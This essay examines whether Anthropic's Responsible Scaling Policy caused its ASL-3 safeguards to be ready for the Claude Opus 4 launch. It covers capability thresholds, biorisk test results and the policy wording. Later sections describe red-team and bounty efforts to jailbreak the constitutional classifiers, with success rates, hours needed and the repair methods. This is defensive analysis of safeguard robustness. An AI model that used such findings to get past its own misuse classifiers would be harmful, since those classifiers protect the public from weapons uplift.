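# Did Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy make its ASL-3 safeguards ready in time? The May 2025 activation as a test case

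## The activation of May 2025 and how to test what caused it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023. The voluntary policy ties the protections around a model to what the model can do. Until it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) described catastrophic harm as being on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. The company's board approved the policy and must approve any change to it, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic set up.

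On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier Claude model had carried. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had called for protections of this kind for twenty months, and the company said they were working on launch day. The policy may have led the company to build them in time, or the company may have built them for other reasons and then attributed them to the policy. The difference matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on voluntary policies of this kind.

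### The safety levels

The RSP sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic (2023) loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials. Each level is a set of measures, though people also say "an ASL-3 model" to mean a model capable enough to need the ASL-3 measures. ASL-1 requires no protections and suits systems such as a chess program. ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model until May 2025. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, enforces a usage policy, runs automated detection of misuse, and keeps its security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves.

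ASL-3 consists of two standards. The Deployment Standard requires Anthropic to show that its safeguards are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The Security Standard requires it to protect the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, against theft by most attackers. These include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The deployment safeguards depend on this security because filters around a model work only while it runs on systems that Anthropic or its partners control. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the filters. Anthropic could not reverse such a theft, though it can repair a filter after someone gets past it.

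A Capability Threshold is a level of ability, which Anthropic specifies in advance, at which a model needs the next level of protection. The threshold that mattered in May 2025 was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force at the launch, sets this threshold at the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such weapons. A model also gets the ASL-3 protections if Anthropic cannot show that the model falls well short of the threshold.

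### What Anthropic announced

On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied both models, attributes the difference to their test results. Opus 4 did substantially better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks related to acquiring a virus, and several outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Sonnet 4 had improved less and stayed below the level of concern. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision with the chief executive, after one internal team had tested the models and a second had criticised the first team's findings.

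Anthropic described the activation as precautionary and did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It said it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed the model did not. But it had ruled out a need for ASL-4.

The new misuse safeguards were narrowly designed to stop users from getting long, step-by-step help with a weapons project, not to block single facts that anyone can look up. Their central part is a set of classifier guards, separate language models that monitor Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a small class of harmful content. Anthropic also counted more than 100 new security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, and another requires a second person's approval before an employee can access the weights.

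*Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic's product announcement of the same day, gives ASL-3 half a sentence near the end, after long passages on coding. Opus 4 was the company's most powerful model, and holding it back would have had a commercial cost. A test of the policy has to account for that pressure.

### The sequence of events

- **19 September 2023.** Version 1.0 of the RSP takes effect. It contains a first description of ASL-3, with a note beside it that the company is "currently preparing these measures".
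- **15 October 2024.** Anthropic replaces the text with a rewrite, version 2.0, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Alongside it the company posts a non-binding outline of the ASL-3 safeguards it plans to build.
- **24 February 2025.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes out under ASL-2. In its system card Anthropic sees a "substantial probability" that the next model will need ASL-3, and reports "significant progress" towards being ready for it.
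- **After that launch.** Anthropic decides to protect its next top model in advance, whether or not testing has shown a need by then.
- **31 March 2025.** Version 2.1 mainly clarifies which capabilities would call for more than ASL-3.
- **14 May 2025.** Version 2.2 amends a footnote about which insiders the Security Standard has to guard against.
- **22 May 2025.** Opus 4 launches under ASL-3, 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and eight days after version 2.2.

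The decision to protect the next model early has the least certain date in the series. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the activation, places it after the February launch but doesn't name a day. Anthropic says it wanted to have the protections ready before the policy might require them and to start refining them early. The shorter public post puts the decision "in the lead up to" Opus 4, which could mean March or early May. A decision in March could have prompted work over most of the 87 days, whereas one in May would have done little more than confirm the state of work already done.

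The 87 days were also only the last part of the preparation. Seventeen months had passed between the first version of the policy and the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On launch day, Anthropic said in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) that it was well placed to meet the ASL-3 requirements soon, and pointed to its published research on classifiers. So a good part of the work predated the decision to activate, though it is harder to establish what drove that work during those seventeen months.

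### The claim under test

Anthropic judged that its original policy had succeeded as "an internal forcing function". The company had hoped that the policy would speed up work on important safeguards by making them a condition of training and releasing new models. Anthropic (2026) gave this assessment in the post introducing version 3.0, which replaced the whole policy in February 2026, and put the forcing function first among the ways it had expected the original to work. It has revised the text several times since, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the non-profit METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, also puts forcing functions first among their goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

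A forcing function is a commitment that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise have done later, less well or not at all. To show that Anthropic's policy was a forcing function, we have to consider what the company would have done without it, because it might have built the same safeguards just as soon anyway.

Anthropic had already made this argument before 2026. When it launched the policy, it argued that a rule which might halt the training of stronger models gave it a direct reason to solve the safety problems standing in the way. It warned that ASL-3 would take "intense research and engineering effort to comply with in time". In the policy itself, Anthropic expected "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and the activation came within that period. These statements carry more weight than the later verdict because the company wrote them before it knew how things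 would turn out.

Outsiders wanted a stricter commitment from the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the 2026 rewrite, Zvi described the central point of the levels as binding Anthropic to keep its word even when doing so was difficult, or at least to admit that it hadn't. On that view, the informative cases are those where complying was against the company's interests.

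### Four explanations

Readiness here means that the required measures were in place and working on launch day. If they were, at least four things could have caused it.

Engineers may have built classifiers and secured the model weights because the RSP required both before the next model could launch. If so, they would have worked on something else without the policy.

Anthropic may instead have relabelled work that it would have done anyway. Any company whose main asset is its model weights has reason to guard them, and business customers ask for security certificates. The people who wrote the policy were also worried about biological weapons before they wrote it, and that worry could have led to both the policy and the safeguards without either causing the other.

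A third possibility is that Anthropic fitted the requirement to the safeguards it had ready. It writes its own policy and can amend it, so it can close a gap between the requirement and the safeguards by changing either one.

Anthropic may instead have held Opus 4 until the safeguards were ready to launch with it. Version 1.0 of the policy committed Anthropic to delaying deployment whenever its models outpaced its safety measures, so waiting would have followed the policy as written. It would also mean that the safeguards were late and that Anthropic moved the launch back to accommodate them.

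These explanations can all be true at once, for different measures. For example, the policy may have produced the classifiers, while ordinary security practice produced most of the controls on staff laptops and the company narrowed one requirement it could not meet. Whether the policy was the cause therefore has to be judged separately for each measure. But the explanations imply different facts, which outsiders can sometimes check.

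| Explanation | Start dates | Late changes of wording | Delays | Comparison cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy caused the work | After the policy named the measure, or a marked speed-up as models neared the threshold | None that excuse unfinished work | Launches or other projects give way when safeguards lag | Developers without the requirement do less, or do it later |
| Anthropic relabelled the work | Before the policy, or in step with customers' and auditors' demands | None needed | None, since complying costs little extra | Similar developers build similar measures at about the same time |
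| Anthropic fitted the requirement to what was ready | No particular pattern | A narrowing shortly before launch, at the points where work fell short | None: the wording moves and the date stays | The wording also loosens ahead of other deadlines |
| Anthropic fitted the launch date to readiness | No particular pattern, though measures reach completion just before launch | None needed | A finished model waits for its safeguards | Models that need only ASL-2 go out without such a wait |

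Some of these signs are weaker than they look. An early start does not prove relabelling, because a company can begin a measure for its own reasons but finish it only because of a deadline. A smooth launch does not settle much either, because there would have been no need for a delay if the policy had worked well and early enough, or if it had required no extra effort. This makes the first two explanations the hardest to tell apart. Only start dates, evidence about who moved onto which project, and comparison cases can separate them.

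Anthropic accepted the stricter level in May 2025 as a precaution, without proof that it had to, which makes the cause of the activation harder still to identify. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, includes among Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite that the old policy gave the company a motive not to declare a threshold reached, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 went against that motive, which may reflect caution. But admitting uncertainty about Opus 4 may also have become easy because the safeguards were nearly finished. In that case, the policy shaped readiness, but readiness shaped the decision to activate just as much. The February forecast about the next model counts somewhat against this second explanation, because Anthropic made it before it had final results for Opus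 4. However, the same system card already reported progress on the safeguards, so the forecast does not rule the explanation out.

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the first explanation being accepted. That is a reason to prefer documents it published before the launch over those it wrote afterwards, and dated changes over general statements of intent.

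The order of the assessment follows from what each explanation assumes. Readiness can only be judged against a fixed requirement, so the first step is to establish what was due and when. The second and third steps are to check the safeguards against misuse and the protection of the weights against the requirement as it stood at launch. The fourth is to determine whether the requirement changed before launch, since a measure can pass under the new wording and fail under the old. The fifth is to date each measure to see which ones the policy could have caused. For those measures, the sixth step is to trace how the policy affected staffing, spending and launch decisions at Anthropic. The last is to examine cases in which the target, the policy or the pressure was different, since these are the nearest available substitute for an Anthropic that never had an RSP.

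## Working out what was due and when

Version 2.2 of the RSP set no date by which Anthropic had to finish its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had to test each new model and decide from the results whether the model needed stronger protection. Whether the safeguards were ready in time therefore depends on when Opus 4 first needed them.

### How a model came to need ASL-3

Testing began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. Under version 2.2, a model qualified if its results on risk-related tests improved by as much as if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computing power, or if six months' worth of further training and better prompting methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full testing at any time.

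In full testing, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the CBRN-3 threshold, even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. That meant mapping the most likely routes to a weapon and finding strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those routes required. Anthropic had to test versions of the model without safety training, because an attacker might get past that training or steal the weights. It also had to forecast, informally, how much the results would improve before the next round of testing.

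The threshold depends on how much more an attacker could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no expertise at the start. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. The main text uses the phrase "create/obtain and deploy" for such weapons, while the appendix uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying". The "or" in the appendix suggests that significant help with a single stage could be enough to meet the threshold.

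The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether Anthropic had made its case. If it had not, the company promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant applying the ASL-3 standards and confirming that the model did not need ASL-4. A model could therefore need ASL-3 even if no one had shown that it was dangerous.

Version 2.0 of the policy introduced this burden of proof in October 2024. Until then, the policy relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. The company dropped them because fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger the safeguards too early. The change made it harder to clear a model on a technicality, but left more to the judgement of the two people who decided.

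### What the policy allowed if the safeguards were late

If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still allow a launch by approving interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" as ASL-3 but were faster or simpler to set up. To prevent misuse, Anthropic suggested blocking some of the model's answers, switching to a weaker model for a dangerous subject, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. To prevent theft, it suggested keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to see the plan for these measures.

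If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It expected to take these steps only rarely. It also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable as one that needed the Security Standard until that standard was in place.

The two halves of ASL-3 could therefore fall due at different times. The policy sets conditions for when Anthropic may "deploy or store" a model, so the weights needed ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model required ASL-3, even if no customer had access yet. The safeguards against misuse by customers could wait until the launch on 22 May. That is the right date for judging the misuse safeguards, but it may be too late for judging security. Anthropic describes the steps in its decision in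 the system card but does not date them. If the decision came before version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, an earlier wording of the Security Standard applied when the obligation arose.

Anthropic also had a softer security target, unrelated to weapons. It aimed to meet, or nearly meet, the Security Standard by the time a model could do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Both new models were near that point. One test was to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, both above the pass mark of 20%. On the other test, a set of 42 hard software problems, Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, short of the required half. So the policy gave Anthropic a reason to finish its security work in early 2025 even if Opus 4 had turned out to pose no biological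 danger.

### A deadline that the company could move

This procedure set time limits only for testing. A new round was due after six months of accumulated improvements, and Anthropic hoped to finish each round, including the decision, within about a month. No clause required Anthropic to have classifiers or new security controls in place by a set date.

Anthropic could postpone the deadline for its ASL-3 safeguards by training a weaker model or holding back a strong one. The safeguards could therefore be late only relative to a launch or training run that the company wanted to go ahead with. Lateness would then show up as a postponed launch, an interim measure, a pause in training or a change to the requirement. It is still reasonable to call the launch of Opus 4 a deadline, because Anthropic was competing with other developers and had a strong commercial reason not to wait. The policy turned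 that market pressure into pressure to finish the safeguards.

Anthropic also influenced the date by choosing which tests to run, since a test that isn't run can't produce a worrying result. An uplift trial, one of the more expensive tests for this danger, measures how much better people perform a task with a model's help. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under version 2.2, weak testing should have made the safeguards due, because Anthropic needed strong evidence to conclude that a model did not need them. But Anthropic itself judged whether its evidence was strong enough.

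### Why Anthropic could not rule out Opus 4

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A poor score on a rule-out test shows that a model is safely below the threshold, while a high score on a rule-in test shows that it has probably crossed it. Rule-in tests are harder to build, and most of the company's tests were rule-out tests. The table gives the main results for both models.

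| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial: score relative to the control group | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Bioweapons knowledge: questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
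| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Near it on three |
| Designing DNA that assembles into a virus and escapes screening | Success at both for one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

In the weapons-planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for participants with Sonnet 4, and 63% for those with Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error. The Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had defined as acceptable,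 but Anthropic considered this too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

This caution was justified, because the trial was small and its results were too imprecise to clear a model that scored so close to the threshold for significant added risk. Anthropic reports the control group's average as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the true figure were 12%, the same score for Opus 4 would be more than five times as high, which is past the threshold. If it were 38%, the score would be only about 1.7 times as high.

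The results of the long virology tasks were a clearer warning. Anthropic developed these tasks with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the contractor Signature Science and Deloitte. A model with access to software tools had to plan how to obtain a dangerous pathogen and write the laboratory protocols. On the first task, the best of five attempts by Opus 4 scored 0.83, just over Anthropic's threshold for ruling a model in. On the second, its score fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation.

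Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days, in an exercise with no pass mark. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, though both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Other tests could no longer separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. On the virology questions with images, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts, so another high score meant little. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, but Anthropic doubted the human grading. Together, the results did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but too many scores were high to make a convincing case that it was far below.

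### Why Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Anthropic gave several reasons for clearing Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4. Sonnet 4 raised participants' scores in the planning trial by much less than Opus 4 did, and Deloitte found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Sonnet 4's virology results had also improved only slightly.

The case had gaps, however. Sonnet 4 scored too high on both virology tasks for Anthropic to rule it out, which required a score below 0.50. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the level for ruling it *in*, but that is an easier standard to meet. The planning trial had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. If the control group's true average were 12%, Sonnet 4's result would be 3.5×, over the limit of 2.8×. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

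Both decisions are defensible, but neither follows automatically from the numbers. A stricter company could have put both models under ASL-3, while a more lenient one could have cleared both by pointing to the 2.53× figure, the critical errors and the unremarkable knowledge scores. Anthropic had made this kind of argument about the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that the model gave novices some help, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

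The system card also suggests that Anthropic was not trying very hard to show that Opus 4 could do without ASL-3 protections. It says the company focused on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. This fits the earlier decision to protect the next top model whatever the tests showed, which left the company little reason to spend testing time on ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4.

### Required or precautionary

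Anthropic presented the activation as a choice, saying in its announcement that the RSP "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. On this reading, Opus 4 was not confirmed to need ASL-3, and Anthropic did more than the policy required. If the classifiers had been delayed by two months, it could have launched the model under ASL-2 and continued testing. If the reading is right, the safeguards were ready before any deadline, and the policy could have sped them up only because Anthropic expected to need them later.

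On a stricter reading, the policy required ASL-3 as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The same announcement supports this reading. A few paragraphs earlier, Anthropic explains that it must apply a higher standard if models reach a threshold, or "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" it. Under this reading, launching Opus 4 with anything weaker than the full ASL-3 safeguards, or interim measures of equal strength, would have broken the policy.

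The best textual support for the first reading is another footnote, in which Anthropic foresees a long period when it cannot rule out the risk "to our satisfaction, and thus choose to implement the Required Safeguards". The word "choose" makes the safeguards sound voluntary. But the footnote is attached to Anthropic's promise to act as though the model has crossed the threshold, and that promise is not optional. Anthropic can judge whether the evidence is satisfactory, but once it decides that it isn't, it must implement the safeguards.

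Anthropic did decide this about Opus 4. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company as having "determined that clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The system card reports that Anthropic was "unable to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards". Both statements closely match the condition in the policy, so the stricter reading is the better one for launch day.

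The word "precautionary" is still accurate in two respects. Anthropic did not know that Opus 4 was dangerous, and it decided to prepare the safeguards before it had the final test results. Preparing them was voluntary at that point, but the safeguards became obligatory when the tests did not rule out the danger.

The deadline was binding, but Anthropic had some control over whether it applied. Once the company found that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, its policy did not allow it to launch the model without them. The evidence was mixed enough, though, that Anthropic might have reached the opposite finding, especially if the safeguards had been far from ready. A deadline of this kind puts much less pressure on a company that is willing to stretch the evidence than on one that judges its own models honestly.

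### Whether later evidence settled the matter

In February 2026, nine months after the launch, Anthropic still could not say whether its models had crossed the threshold. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company had expected the thresholds to be much clearer.

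Under version 2.2, a model could need ASL-3 because it had become more dangerous or because the available tests had become too easy to show that it was safe. Both seem to have happened with Opus 4. The due date therefore depended partly on how quickly Anthropic and its partners could develop harder tests.

Laboratory experiments could in principle give a better answer than written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do real laboratory work (METR, 2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory, with harmless materials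 and no instructor, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Opus 4.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

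Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with the models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further in most of the intermediate steps. Across all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. However, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

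These findings make a very large effect in mid-2025 less likely, but they do not show that Opus 4 was below CBRN-3. Under Anthropic's threshold, an attacker has up to a year, whereas the participants had 156 hours. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They could also switch between companies' models, so the trial did not measure Opus 4 by itself. The control group had the internet of 2025, not that of 2023. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

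This may be the trial Anthropic meant when it wrote in February 2026 that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results. Hong and colleagues published theirs six days before that statement, and it fits the description. Anthropic had also said in the Opus 4 system card that it was funding longer studies of laboratory skills. But it did not name the trial, and Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the study, does not list Anthropic among its funders. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site thanks the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum brings together major AI developers and has worked with Anthropic on biological risk, so Anthropic may have contributed through it. The models in the trial also ran without safety classifiers, which for Opus 4 would normally have required an exemption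 from Anthropic.

### Forecasts and the launch date

Anthropic's forecasts of September 2023 and February 2025 gave it some warning that it would need ASL-3, but the February forecast referred to its next model instead of a date. Anthropic decided when to release that model, so it knew the likely due date better than any outsider could. It also had an incentive to plan the safeguards and the launch together.

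It is difficult to tell whether the launch waited for the safeguards, but indirect evidence suggests that any wait was short. According to the system card, Anthropic trained Opus 4 on internet data from as late as March 2025. That leaves less than twelve weeks for the rest of the training, the testing and any delay, so a finished model cannot have waited for many months. Sonnet 4, which did not need the new safeguards, came out on the same day. If Anthropic held back Opus 4, it either held back Sonnet 4 as well or happened to finish the smaller model later. Anthropic's later statement that ASL-3 came at "reasonable costs" to its operations also counts somewhat against a long delay, though the company made it in a review of its own policy.

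The safeguards may have brought the launch forward. Anthropic explains in the activation report that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, and that it was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model. Without ASL-3 protections, it would have had to finish the evaluation first and reach a favourable result. Better evidence can take months to gather. The laboratory trial began five weeks after the launch, and its results appeared the following February. The safeguards allowed Anthropic to sell Opus 4 while the question was still open, which gave it a commercial reason to have them ready.

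## Checking the safeguards against misuse

The Deployment Standard sets seven criteria that Anthropic had to meet to show that Opus 4 was robust to persistent misuse on launch day. Anthropic judged its own compliance. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains the reasoning but omits trade secrets and details that could help an attacker.

### The seven criteria

Most of the criteria concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points.

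| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways to cause a catastrophe with the model | Consultations with Deloitte, SecureBio and a wider group of experts |
| Defence in depth | Build several layers, each able to catch what the others miss | Training to refuse, classifier guards, offline monitoring, a bug bounty, threat intelligence |
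| Red-teaming | Show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently | Large tests of earlier classifiers and smaller tests of near-final ones |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it would find and repair breaches before they made an attacker much more dangerous | Retraining the classifiers against new attacks, often within 1 to 10 days |
| Monitoring | Specify in advance what evidence would show an acceptable risk, and review it regularly | A list of things to watch, a yearly reassessment, and corrective action within 30 days of a serious change |
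| Trusted users | Set conditions for giving someone weaker safeguards, with other controls to compensate | Manual vetting and continued monitoring |
| Third-party environments | Document how models on partners' platforms meet the other criteria | Internal documents; the same classifiers and access rules on every platform |

Anthropic cited measures for every criterion, and they match those in its non-binding plan of October 2024. The plan described four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that check conversations afterwards, and a procedure for repairing jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that all four were in place at launch.

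Offline monitoring uses slower classifiers, which cannot stop an answer in time but can be larger and more accurate than the real-time ones. They help Anthropic notice jailbreaks already in use. The bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, one that works across most questions in a domain. If finding a good one takes a skilled person 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. For threat intelligence, Anthropic pays vendors to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

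Some customers, such as biology laboratories, may have legitimate reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block. Anthropic can exempt them after checking that the organisation is genuine, takes basic security measures and has followed the usage policy. It can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. On partners' platforms, monitoring and repairs work somewhat differently for technical reasons.

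Outsiders cannot check everything in the table because Anthropic keeps its threat models and its documents on partners' platforms secret. Its public answer on monitoring is the weakest of the seven. The criterion required Anthropic to specify evidence in advance. Anthropic listed seven things it would watch, including leaked credentials and the public availability of jailbreaks, but it did not say at what level it would conclude that the safeguards were failing.

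### How the classifier guards work

Anthropic relied mainly on the classifier guards. They are separate from Opus 4, so a prompt that defeats the model's own training still has to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them.

The developers start with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. For Opus 4, Anthropic used three categories: prohibited uses, uses that might be legitimate but are relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless uses. A language model without safety training then generates large numbers of requests and answers for each category. The developers create more examples by translating and rewording these, applying known jailbreak techniques, and using a language model to generate new attacks. They also add harmless conversations collected from contractors, so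 that the classifiers learn not to block ordinary users.

In the original design, the developers use this material to train an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which reads the answer as the model produces it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

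Sharma and colleagues train the output classifier to judge an answer as it is being written, because a classifier that judged only the finished text would act after the user had already read it. Each training answer has a label of 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The training penalty adds up the gaps between this label and the classifier's estimate after each token, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening.

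A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent users. The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made the product almost unusable. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, though it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test with chemical weapons questions, this version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

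### How hard the classifiers were to beat

Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to test the strict prototype. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausibly as few as about 3,200). They had to get answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nobody managed all ten with a single jailbreak, although nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six. In one report that at first seemed completely successful, the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a software fault let the answer continue briefly.

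The classifiers did worse in a second test, which was open to the public and used eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after succeeding on seven questions, they each needed at least three more hours for the last one.

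The testers had an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, to tell them whether their answers were good enough. On the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice who cannot tell a correct protocol from a wrong one would have had a harder time. But 339 people obtained at least one answer, so the classifiers were much better at preventing sustained help than at preventing any help.

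Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks made the answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers contained 59% to 75% of the detail that an unguarded model gave on average. Anthropic calls the unguarded scores "consistently much higher", but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better (4.8 against 4.4). Anthropic concedes that the testers had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

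A small trial gives better support for the argument. Anthropic divided 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a jailbreak that an expert had found. The third group did about as well as the internet-only group, despite having an extra day, and the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. The trial measured the relevant outcome, how much a jailbreak helps a novice, but it covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others are equally clumsy.

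None of the large tests used the classifiers that Anthropic launched with Opus 4. Anthropic made the launch classifiers smaller, because large ones are expensive to run, and set them to block fewer legitimate requests. It acknowledges that both changes could make them easier to bypass. The public test also concerned chemistry, while the launch classifiers covered biology.

For the near-final classifiers, Anthropic relied mostly on automated tests. It replayed attacks that had succeeded against an early version during the bounty. The near-final system blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the invited testers. It also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. On two public sets of biology questions, it blocked only 64.6% and 72.3%, but Anthropic did not expect it to block everything because the sets left out the most dangerous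 material.

These percentages are reassuring about old attacks, but human tests remain better evidence of how the new system would hold up against a determined person who studies it and adapts. Anthropic ran a bounty on the new classifiers before launch, using them to guard Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Through this and other red-teaming, it found several working jailbreaks and said it had a remedy for each.

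### How fast Anthropic could repair a breach

Some jailbreaks were bound to succeed, so the case for the safeguards also depends on Anthropic's ability to block new attacks once it finds them. Its main method is to have a language model write many variations on a new attack and then retrain the classifier on them. To test this, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the invited red-teaming by date, retrained the classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The later attacks succeeded 11% of the time before the retraining and 0.53% of the time after it.

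Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. The repair also raised the rate of mistaken blocks on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

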